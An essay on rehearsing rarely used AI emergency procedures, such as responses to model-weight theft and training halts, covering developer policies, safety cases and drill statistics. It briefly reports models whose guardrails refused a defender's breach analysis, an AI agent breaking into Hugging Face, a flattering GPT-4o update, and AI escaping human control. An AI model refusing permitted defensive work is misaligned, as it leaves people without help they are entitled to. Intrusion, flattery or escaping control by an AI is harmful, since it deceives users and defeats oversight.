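# Testing Emergency Procedures That Are Rarely Used, and What Untested Ones Mean for a Safety Case

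## What is a rarely triggered safeguard?

A rarely triggered safeguard is a device or procedure that acts only when an uncommon event occurs, so ordinary operation does not show whether it works. Examples include fire sprinklers and the system that shuts down a chemical plant when its normal controls fail. AI developers also have such safeguards, though theirs consist mostly of people following a plan. One is the response to a theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Another safeguard is halting training when a test shows that the model has a dangerous ability.

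Such a safeguard can go unused for years while a developer, its customers and perhaps a regulator all rely on it. People outside the company, and often those inside it, find it hard to tell whether that reliance is justified.

### Daily use and rare use

Unlike a rarely triggered safeguard, a content filter is exercised by every request. This software screens what people ask a chatbot and blocks requests for, say, help with a weapon. Customers complain when it blocks too much, outside researchers who earn bounties for breaking it report what they find, and staff can search old logs for misuse that it missed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, relied on such evidence. For models with certain dangerous abilities, the company promised to name in advance the findings that would show the system was running within an accepted range of risk,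 and then to keep reviewing its performance.

There is a lot of feedback, though it is imperfect because somebody who gets past the filter has no reason to mention it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of opening more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it said they used to train their own systems. The company's defences did not prevent those exchanges, but the exchanges left a record that staff could count and learn from.

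The response to weight theft gets nothing like that. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report of autumn 2026, noted that there are few known cases of stolen weights. A developer that has never had such a theft has no past responses to study. And a quiet year is ambiguous: staff would see the same silence if no thief came and if a thief came and the alarm failed. (Even without that ambiguity, the statistics of a quiet record are discouraging.)

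Safety engineers call an occasion on which a safeguard is needed a demand. For example, a thief copying weights out of a data centre is a demand on the theft response. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a safeguard as low demand if demands come less than once a year, high demand if they come more than once a year, and continuous if the demand never stops. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reprints examples from the standard, including chemical plant protection and anti-lock brakes, which act on demand, and the electronic controls that move an aircraft's wing and tail surfaces, which work continuously.

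Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the frequency of demands changes what an engineer needs to know. If a safeguard in constant use fails, an accident may follow directly, so engineers ask how often it fails. In low-demand mode, a dangerous failure "may remain hidden for some time" and harms nobody until a demand arrives, so engineers ask how likely the safeguard is to be already broken at that moment. The dividing line of one demand a year is a convention, which Lundteigen and Rausand treat as open to discussion.

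### Hidden failures

The chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed is its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A theft response that would fail in one theft out of five has a PFD of 0.2 (an illustrative figure). Lundteigen and Rausand average this probability over the time τ between two tests:

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{avg} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \mathrm{PFD}(t)\,dt$$

Here PFD(t) is the chance that a dangerous fault has appeared by time t after the last test. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a constant average rate of one every ten years, that a test finds every fault, and that staff repair each one at once. With a test every year, the average PFD is about 5%. If the same safeguard goes untested for ten years, the average is about 37%, and the chance that it is already broken by the end of the tenth year is about 63%, because faults can go undetected for longer.

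Multiplying the average PFD by the rate of demands gives the rate of harmful events. At one demand every ten years and a PFD of 5% (illustrative figures again), harm follows about once in two hundred years instead of once in ten, a twentyfold reduction. A safeguard's credit is the risk reduction claimed for it in an argument that a system is safe.

The formula assumes that the safeguard works at the start of every interval. That assumption is justified for a valve that passed its test last week, but not for an emergency procedure that nobody has ever run. The procedure may have been faulty since it was written, in which case its PFD is already high at time zero and recent paperwork does not reduce it.

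A latent failure is a fault that stays hidden until someone tests or needs the safeguard, such as an out-of-hours phone list that still names a manager who left in the spring. Some equipment detects its own faults, and Lundteigen and Rausand treat these as a negligible part of the problem because repair normally follows quickly. A proof test is a periodic test meant to find the faults that the equipment doesn't detect.

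A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several safeguards at once. If the intruder who took the weights also controls the company's messaging system, the alert and the call to the response team can fail together.

A break-in during July 2026 seems to show both kinds of failure. An AI agent had infiltrated Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, and the company tried to use leading American models to help analyse the breach. The models' safety guardrails blocked the work, as Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* recounts. Although those guardrails run constantly, ordinary use had left Hugging Face unaware that they would block a defender in the middle of an attack, or at least unprepared for it. Switching to another leading American model did not help, because similar guardrails blocked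 the work there too. So even a safeguard in constant use is tested only under the conditions that arise in that use.

### Five steps, two triggers

An emergency procedure has five steps: detect the event, decide what to do, act, hold the safe state, and recover. The trigger is the observation or finding that is supposed to start the procedure. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a similar sequence for AI systems that escape human control, running from detection and verification through containment and removal of the threat to recovery. He matches it to the incident-response cycle of the US standards agency NIST. Verification belongs under "decide" in the five-step version, because people rarely settle whether an alarm is real without also arguing about the consequences of believing it.

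Holding is a separate step because it is easy to forget. Gruetzemacher points out that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts everyone back in the original danger. A procedure can also start well and then fail. Lundteigen and Rausand make a comparable distinction for a fire pump, where engineers need both the probability that it fails to start and the probability that it keeps running for the time required.

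If someone has copied the weights out of the developer's network, an alert about unusual outgoing traffic or a tip from an intelligence agency might reveal it. Someone then has to judge whether the warning is real, and that person needs the authority to cut off machines that paying customers are using. Acting on a false alarm also causes problems. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that an unneeded activation, which engineers call a spurious trip, often interrupts production and can create hazards of its own. For example, when a railway signalling system trips for no reason, staff temporarily direct trains by hand and may send two into the same section of track.

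If the decision is to act, staff close the route the thief used, revoke credentials, preserve the logs and tell the government. They keep those restrictions in place until they have good reason to believe the thief is gone. Recovery means restoring normal service on systems they can trust again.

None of this recovers the stolen weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI emergencies, says that stolen weights cannot be "unreleased" and that dealing with them may take international coordination with everyone who holds a copy. It concludes that most of the preparation for this scenario should go into prevention. That seems right, but a response after the theft can still limit the consequences by stopping the thief from taking the next model and giving others time to prepare for what the stolen one can do. If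 the theft is detected while the copying is still under way, the response may also save part of the weights.

This also undermines the simple arithmetic above. A chemical plant's shutdown system succeeds when it brings the plant to a safe state. After a completed theft there is no fully safe state to reach, so anyone who quotes a probability of failure for the response first has to define success.

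The other trigger is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, that shows a dangerous capability during training. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Detecting that a model has reached one takes slow analysis. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. The company aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

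The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer were to make the decision. If the security the model required was not yet in place, their options included moving the weights to an isolated network and pausing the training of any model at least as capable. As a last resort, the company would delete the weights. Recovery meant resuming training once the company had put the required security in place and established that it was sufficient.

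All of this except deletion is reversible, and the weights never leave the building, so the halt is probably the easier of the two procedures technically. The hard part is keeping the pause in place when it costs money every day and is based on a finding that reasonable colleagues may dispute.

The two triggers can also occur together. In the theft scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a developer wants to stop further development because its safeguards are not ready, and a foreign state steals the weights while everyone is still discussing what to do. The model whose development it is most important to halt is also the one most worth stealing. For a related scenario, in which AI systems accelerate AI research beyond anyone's control, they propose that the federal government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. One emergency may therefore require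 the same few people to carry out both procedures.

### Existence, executability and effectiveness

A developer asked whether it is ready for a theft of its model weights may respond with a document. The document shows that a procedure exists, but the developer needs separate evidence that people can carry it out, and further evidence that doing so would reduce the harm.

A written plan might give one executive the sole authority to disconnect a data centre. If that executive is on a long flight when the alert comes, nobody can execute the procedure. In another case, the executive answers at once and staff disconnect everything within minutes, but a thief finished copying data nine days earlier. A drill that starts with the alert would record this as a success because staff executed the procedure perfectly, even though it did very little about the theft itself.

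An organisation can also fail an earlier question and still pass a later one, because people sometimes manage without a plan. After the American models proved useless to it, Hugging Face analysed and contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone can download and run. An organisation may be more capable than its documents suggest, though it would be rash to rely on that.

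Anthropic's 2025 policy kept the first two separate. The company promised in one sentence to write procedures for both triggers and in another to run exercises. The same policy provided for audits that would sample the "operating effectiveness" of security controls. The term can be confusing, because auditors use it for whether a control works in practice as its designers intended. An auditor can sample access logs, but not past responses to weight theft at a company that has never had one. Even an audit that found no problems would mostly show executability, meaning that people do what the design requires, and the design might still be poor.

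### What a safety case adds

These distinctions matter most when a developer has to justify relying on a procedure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed.

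The safety consultancy Adelard describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. For example, a developer might claim that staff can stop a training run within an hour of being told to, cite as evidence a drill in which they took forty minutes, and argue that the drill was similar enough to a real halt for the result to apply.

Safety cases tend to leave out the argument, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for this omission. It might be acceptable for a content filter, since the evidence comes from the filter doing its actual job. For a weight-theft response, the evidence nearly always comes from something else, such as a drill, a simulation or an incident at another company, so the reasons for thinking it transfers make up most of the case. Critics will also examine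 those reasons for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate.

An untested procedure can still deserve some credit if it is well designed. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests supply only part of the argument. But a century of measurements can support a claim about metal fatigue, while very little besides a written policy supports a claim that a chief executive will halt an expensive training run over a disputed finding. A safety case that just cites this policy shows only that it exists. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and a case that relies on the line "an incident response plan is in place" can easily become one.

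## What have AI developers promised to rehearse?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed in writing, at some point, to rehearse emergencies. OpenAI did so first, in December 2023, when it published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The framework recommended safety drills at least once a year to give staff practised responses to fast-moving emergencies, including ones in which commercial pressure worked against responding. Practice under that pressure would be especially useful for a halt to training. But OpenAI didn't specify which emergencies the drills should cover, and a recommendation in a beta document is only weakly binding.

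Anthropic made a more specific promise in October 2024, when it added an item called "Readiness" to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It left the item unchanged in both 2025 revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company to writing procedures for at least three scenarios: a pause in training after a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets a deployed model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak procedure could include restricting access to the model. The item ends, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

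Read literally, that sentence requires very little. It doesn't specify how often to hold exercises, who takes part, what counts as passing, or whether anyone outside the company is told the result. It also doesn't clearly require an exercise for each scenario, so a company that rehearsed jailbreaks every month and never rehearsed a pause could claim to have kept the promise. Anthropic did give numbers elsewhere in the same policy, such as its expectation that its higher security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Perhaps nobody there yet knew what a good exercise of a training pause looked like, which would be understandable. Still, an outsider had no way to tell whether the company was keeping the promise.

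The promise also mattered more for weight theft and training pauses than for jailbreaks, because exercises were the most direct evidence on offer that the company could carry out those two responses. For jailbreaks on its more dangerous models, Anthropic separately required itself to show that it would find and fix the problem fast enough to prevent a meaningful rise in the danger. It set no such speed requirement for responding to weight theft, where the policy concentrated on keeping thieves out and detecting them, with audits and simulated attacks by outside specialists as checks. A simulated attack can show whether security staff notice an intruder, but it will usually end well before an executive has to decide whether to cut off paying customers. For a training pause, the company committed to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that one might happen, which is useful but does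 not rehearse the pause.

Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could have asked for the exercise records. The company has been willing to publish small lapses. For example, Anthropic (2026) admitted on the web page where it logs changes to the policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late. The later entries on that page, which run to May 2026, do not mention any emergency exercise, held or missed.

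### The policies of 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has eight governance commitments, including keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, protecting staff who report breaches, and the yearly outside review. Readiness is no longer one of them, and the rest of the document doesn't promise emergency exercises. Anthropic undertakes to record the differences between versions in a changelog, but the February entry describes the new text as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for details. The four later entries list unrelated changes, so the readiness commitment was most likely dropped in the February rewrite.

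Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite doesn't explain this. The company reasoned that the overall danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may justify softening a promise to pause, but it isn't a reason to stop practising, because an exercise takes only some staff time and its value hardly depends on what competitors are doing.

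A more plausible explanation is that Anthropic now deals with incident response in a different document. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a new Californian law and other regulation, which covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The scaling policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic explains in version 3.4 that it wants to keep it focused on the most central measures. The announcement of the compliance framework doesn't mention rehearsing incident response, but it is only a summary. The scaling policy alone doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned the commitment, still less that it has stopped holding exercises, but the promise is no longer in the policy that the outside reviewer checks.

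None of the public goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) is to rehearse the response to a detected theft. The goals include hardening the company's internal systems, automating the investigation of attacks and keeping central records of all critical AI development work. If these succeed, staff should detect a theft sooner. The roadmap does mention "testing exercises", but these use intentionally misaligned models to check whether the company's auditing methods work.

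Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed better security than the company had, the fallback was to move the model's weights to an isolated network. In May 2026, while explaining a delay to its long-range security projects, Anthropic wrote in its roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. That doubt may not apply to the fallback, since storing one model's weights is a much smaller job than running a research programme in isolation. A drill in which staff had to move a model to such a network within a week would have been a fairly quick way to test whether the fallback was feasible.

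The pause has also become harder to rehearse. Under the 2025 policy, the decision depended mostly on a model's capabilities and the security around it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay development when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors, but lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It makes a similar commitment if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. More practice seems warranted, because an executive in a drill now has to judge an evaluation result and also estimate, probably from poor information, how far behind the competitors are.

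Other developers have loosened this trigger too. An expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel called this "moving the goalposts". If a company no longer specifies which findings require a halt, staff can still practise stopping the machines, but it is much less clear when they should stop them.

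OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sets out an incident response plan but no drills. Some months earlier, OpenAI had given a fuller account to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. In its answer, printed in the institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company described escalation thresholds, response leads, on-call rotations and coordination between its research, safety, legal and policy staff, and said it had incorporated lessons learned into its formal plans. The printed text does not mention an exercise, but the institute left out part of the answer.

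The same page has less on the other large American developers. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to tell the authorities, where doing so would help, if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents and no commitment to notify governments at either Meta or xAI. xAI had stated a general aim of public transparency about its risk policies. The page has no information about drills at any of the three companies. Other developers have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with such policies in total.

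### Legal duties

Laws could make exercises compulsory, as regulators in some other industries do. The main AI laws so far ask for plans and reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed other duties, including publishing a transparency report before releasing a powerful new model, protecting whistleblowers and reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. None of these duties requires a developer to rehearse anything. The statute also counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that detects a theft before anyone misuses the model may not have to report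 it as one.

SB 53 could still give a promise to run drills some force, because developers face monetary penalties if they fail to keep the commitments in their own frameworks. A company that writes "we will rehearse a weight theft every year" into its framework takes on a legal risk that it would not run by putting the same words in a voluntary policy. That risk also gives its lawyers a reason to leave the sentence out. Anthropic welcomed the law partly because developers could no longer quietly abandon their transparency practices, but the law covers exercises only if a developer has chosen to include them in its framework.

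New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It too relies on written frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, is more detailed about reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of its commitment on serious incidents, signatories must look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases as well as in their own systems. They must report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, and signatories must keep the records for at least five years.

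These reports could become good evidence of how companies respond to real incidents, but only after the fact and only if the authorities publish them. The deadlines may also indirectly encourage some practice. A company with two days to establish what happened and who was harmed would be wise to practice once beforehand, but the commitment on incidents doesn't require it.

### Exercises on the public record

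The Future of Life Institute asked the most direct public question about drills in its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which had developers tick the elements of an emergency response they had in place. The options included a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, a tested ability to restrict particular functions such as web browsing, and a documented plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. The option closest to an exercise was "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months".

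Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM model that Hugging Face turned to, reported all of these. Its answer is the clearest statement by any developer in the institute's 2025 material that it has held an emergency drill. However, Z.ai only repeated the wording of the survey option, which covers both a live drill and a simulation, and gave no date, scenario or finding. The published answer does not show that anyone outside the company confirmed the claim. Because Z.ai releases model weights openly, a rollback would also reach only the copies that the company or its partners run.

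A reported drill is a poor guide to a company's overall safety practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Z.ai, the developer with the fullest answer about drills, a D− overall and an F for governance and accountability, while Anthropic came first with a C+. Those grades combine dozens of indicators, so they don't disprove Z.ai's report of a drill, but they make it hard to believe that Z.ai is the best prepared.

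The other exercises on record are two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held in 2024. In a tabletop exercise, the responsible people talk through a scenario without operating real systems. Government agencies and technology companies took part, and in January 2025 CISA drew on both sessions to publish a playbook on how companies and the government should share information about an incident. Sharing information would matter after a theft of model weights, when a developer needs to warn others quickly, but the playbook is not evidence that any particular developer can cut off a thief or halt a training run.

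| Who | When | Exercise | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, with agencies and companies | June 2024 | Tabletop on an AI security incident | Playbook on sharing information (January 2025) |
| CISA, with agencies and companies | September 2024 | Tabletop on an AI security incident in financial services | Same playbook |
| Z.ai | In the 12 months before its late-2025 survey answer | At least one live drill or simulation, scenario unknown | None |
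| Z.ai | Same period | Tests of model rollback and of restricting functions | None |

In its answer to the institute, OpenAI reported that it had used its rollback mechanism after an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. This real use is better evidence than a drill that the mechanism can withdraw a faulty update from users. It reveals little about how the mechanism would help after the theft of a model, because the copy that matters would be on someone else's machines.

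Two of the three scenarios that Anthropic had promised to prepare for, the theft of a developer's weights and a halt to training, do not appear in the table as known scenarios.

### Silence about drills

Developers may practise more than this short list shows, because companies have reasons to keep exercises private. An honest account of a weight-theft drill would describe gaps in the defences, and thieves could read it. Anthropic redacts parts of its safety roadmap partly for this reason. In its written comment on the survey's question about emergency response, it only referred the institute to its scaling policy and transparency pages, which adds little about whether it practises.

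A developer's public silence about drills is only weak evidence that it holds none. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers hold serious drills, that three in ten of those mention it publicly, and that the other half never claim to hold them. Learning that a given developer has published nothing about drills should then lower the estimated chance that it holds them from 50% to about 41%. The drop would be smaller if companies were more secretive. Silence in reply to a direct question should count for more, because the company had an easy opportunity to take credit.

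Whether a company held no drill or held one without disclosing it matters less for a safety case than for judging the company's character. An outsider deciding how much to rely on a procedure cannot count a drill without seeing evidence of it, even if the drill took place and went well. A regulator or reviewer with access to the records could reasonably reach a different conclusion about the same company.

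Developers could narrow this gap without helping thieves much. To show that they practise, they would only need to publish the date of each exercise, the general type of scenario, whether the real decision-makers took part, and how many faults they found. Anthropic could include this information in the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months, which describe its safeguards, discuss how well they work, and disclose where it has made redactions. The next report could state that the company rehearsed its response to a theft of model weights in a given month with the chief executive taking part, and redact everything else about the exercise.

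## What can a few drills or a quiet record prove?

A year without a theft of model weights is some evidence that thefts are rare. It is no evidence about the response to a theft, because nothing that happened that year depended on whether the response works. Suppose thefts arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then

$$P(\text{no theft in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

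The probability of failure on demand, p, does not appear in this expression, so a quiet year is just as likely with a useless procedure as with a perfect one. A quiet year is therefore not direct evidence about p, though it might indirectly suggest that the company is competent in general. A record without visible harm is hardly better, because it limits only λ multiplied by p. A company with few thefts can look safe even if its response would fail every time.

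Even the frequency of thefts is hard to estimate from a short record. Setting the expression above equal to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/t, so one quiet year is still compatible with three thefts a year, and ten quiet years with about one theft every three years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similarly modest result for software failures. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run without failure for some period should give even odds that it will run without failure for the same length of time again. By the same algebra, ten years without a theft would justify even odds on another ten.

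All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a theft. Medicine has the same problem with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### Drills that all pass

A drill is an artificial demand, so its result can depend on p. If the procedure fails with probability p each time, and the drills are independent of one another, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect run would have had only a 5% chance:

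$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \ \text{ for large } n$$

After four passes the limit is 53%, so a developer that passes a drill every quarter for a year has ruled out, at the usual standard, only a procedure that fails more than about half the time. Twelve passes, or three years of quarterly drills, lower the limit to 22%. Getting to 5% takes 59 passes, or nearly fifteen years, and getting to 1% takes 299, or about seventy-five years. The 3/n shortcut works well for the last two but gives 75% for four drills, so the exact formula is better when n is small.

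In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derived the same limit for early trials of medical treatments, where a handful of patients often show no ill effects. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, a researcher can say with 90% confidence that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but they warn against concluding from such small numbers that a treatment is harmless.

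The 95% confidence level describes the method. If p were 53% or higher, four passes in a row would happen at most one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 53% after four passes, because that probability also depends on what was believed about p before the drills.

### How much the starting opinion matters

Bayesian statistics makes that earlier view explicit as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n passes and no failures, the average of the updated distribution is

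$$E(p \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This gives 17% after four drills, much lower than 53%, mostly because 17% is an average and 53% is an upper limit. The Bayesian 95% upper limit from the same uniform prior is 45%.

The uniform prior is an opinion, and a rather odd one, since it implies a 50% failure rate for any untried procedure. Other people could reasonably start elsewhere. Beta distributions are convenient priors with two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like counts of imaginary failures and successes already seen. The average failure rate after n passes is a/(a + b + n). The table compares the uniform prior with two illustrative alternatives, an optimist's that starts at 5% (a = 1, b = 19) and a pessimist's that starts at 80% (a = 4, b = 1).

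| Drills, all passed | 95% upper limit | Average, uniform prior | Average, optimist | Average, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 53% | 17% | 4.2% | 44% |
| 12 | 22% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.31% | 1.3% |

After four drills, the optimist's and pessimist's estimates still differ by a factor of ten, and the optimist's has barely changed. Anyone who quotes a low failure probability after a year of drills is mostly repeating what they believed before the first one. That may be fine if they had good reasons for the belief, but they should state them.

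### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when software began to control aircraft, because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, under the even-odds rule, an observer with no prior knowledge would need to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it would last another billion.

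To see whether a good prior could make up the difference, Littlewood and Strigini worked through a milder case, in which the software should have an even chance of running for a million hours and the testers have time for only a thousand. For one prior that just reaches this conclusion, an observer must believe before any testing that the software has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the thousand hours of testing add almost nothing. Such strong prior beliefs can be legitimate, but Littlewood and Strigini insisted that they need a scientific foundation, and doubted that the record of any software development method supplied one.

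In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the testing would take. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Finding and repairing bugs during testing doesn't make it practical either. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier debugging experiment on six programs, they found that, for every program, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take at least 45,000 years.

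They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If a program gets one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A theft response is also rarely needed, but a drill takes many people hours. The exception better fits some of the response's automated parts, such as a script that revokes credentials, which staff could run hundreds of times on a copy of the system.

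Nobody needs a weight-theft response that fails only once in a billion thefts. Showing that it fails less than 20% of the time takes 14 drills without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 10% of the time takes 29. These numbers are large but not absurd. Looking back at their 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people kept citing them for fixed numerical limits they had never set. They thought the limit depends on the system, the evidence that can be collected about it, and what is known about similar systems. The 1993 arguments therefore don't show that drills are useless, but they do show that a strong claim will have to get most of its support from other sources.

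### Conservative Bayesian inference

People who assess a safety system usually know something about it before testing, but rarely enough to specify a whole probability distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below one in a thousand". The method then uses the test results to update every prior consistent with those statements, and reports the least favourable answer.

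A small version works for drills. Suppose that a design review leaves an assessor with confidence θ that p is no higher than ε, and with no further opinion. The assessor wants to claim that p is no higher than some looser bound b. In the worst case, a good procedure has p exactly equal to ε and a bad one has p only just above b, because those values make the two hardest to tell apart. After n passes, the confidence in the claim is at least

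$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With illustrative values of θ = 70%, ε = 10% and b = 30%, four passes raise the confidence that p is at most 30% from 70% to 86%, and twelve raise it to 98%. If the review had justified 90% confidence at the start, three passes would be enough to reach 95%. A realistic number of drills, combined with prior evidence, can therefore support a modest claim.

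The result depends heavily on the gap between ε and b. If the assessor can say only "I am 70% confident that p is at most 30%", no number of passes will raise the conservative figure above 70%. The bad procedures might have a p of 30.001%, which no feasible series of drills could distinguish from 30%. Drills help only if the review supports a belief that the procedure is considerably better than the claim requires.

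Cautious assumptions also increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a tester who wants 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the tester needs 4,602 demands without a failure. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the requirement rose to 46,861. They accept that for extremely reliable systems the partial prior must still strongly influence the answer. This confirms what Littlewood and Strigini said about strong claims, though the assessor now has to defend only a few stated beliefs instead of a full prior distribution.

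### Do drills meet the assumptions?

The drill calculations so far assume that the drills are independent, that they resemble real demands, and that the procedure stays the same. Carter and Woolson could reasonably treat patients as independent, and software testers can generate demands at random. All three assumptions are harder to defend for emergency drills.

Four drills with the same shift, scenario and organiser give less evidence than four independent trials. In the extreme case, the first result determines all the others, so the chance of passing n drills is 1 − p for any n, and the 95% upper limit on p stays at 95%, as it is after a single drill. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor only suspects that test results are linked. Their example used the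 reliability target for a safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and an assessor who saw a 5% chance that results tend to repeat. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

That is reasonable because a very long perfect run could come from an excellent system or from tests that the system could not fail. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are unusually easy and test equipment that misses failures. Suppose, again for illustration, that an outsider starts with a uniform prior on p but gives a 10% chance that a company scripts its drills so heavily that any team would pass. The outsider's average estimate of p falls from 50% to 29% after four or five passes. It then rises to 32% after twelve passes and 44% after 59, because heavy scripting becomes the more likely explanation. A company can prevent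 this by running drills that a bad procedure would visibly fail, and by publishing some failures.

The weakest assumption is probably that a drill resembles a real demand. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. A drill usually happens on a weekday when everyone expects it, but a thief picks the time and may well choose a public holiday because the response will be slower. Software testers can at least sample from a record of past inputs, but a developer that has never had a theft has no such record.

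One cautious way to allow for this comes from Littlewood and Strigini, who describe assuming that a system fails whenever an assumption behind the analysis is false. If the drills resemble a share c of real thefts, and the response fails in all the rest, the upper limit becomes

$$p_{\text{upper}} = (1-c) + c\,(1 - 0.05^{1/n})$$

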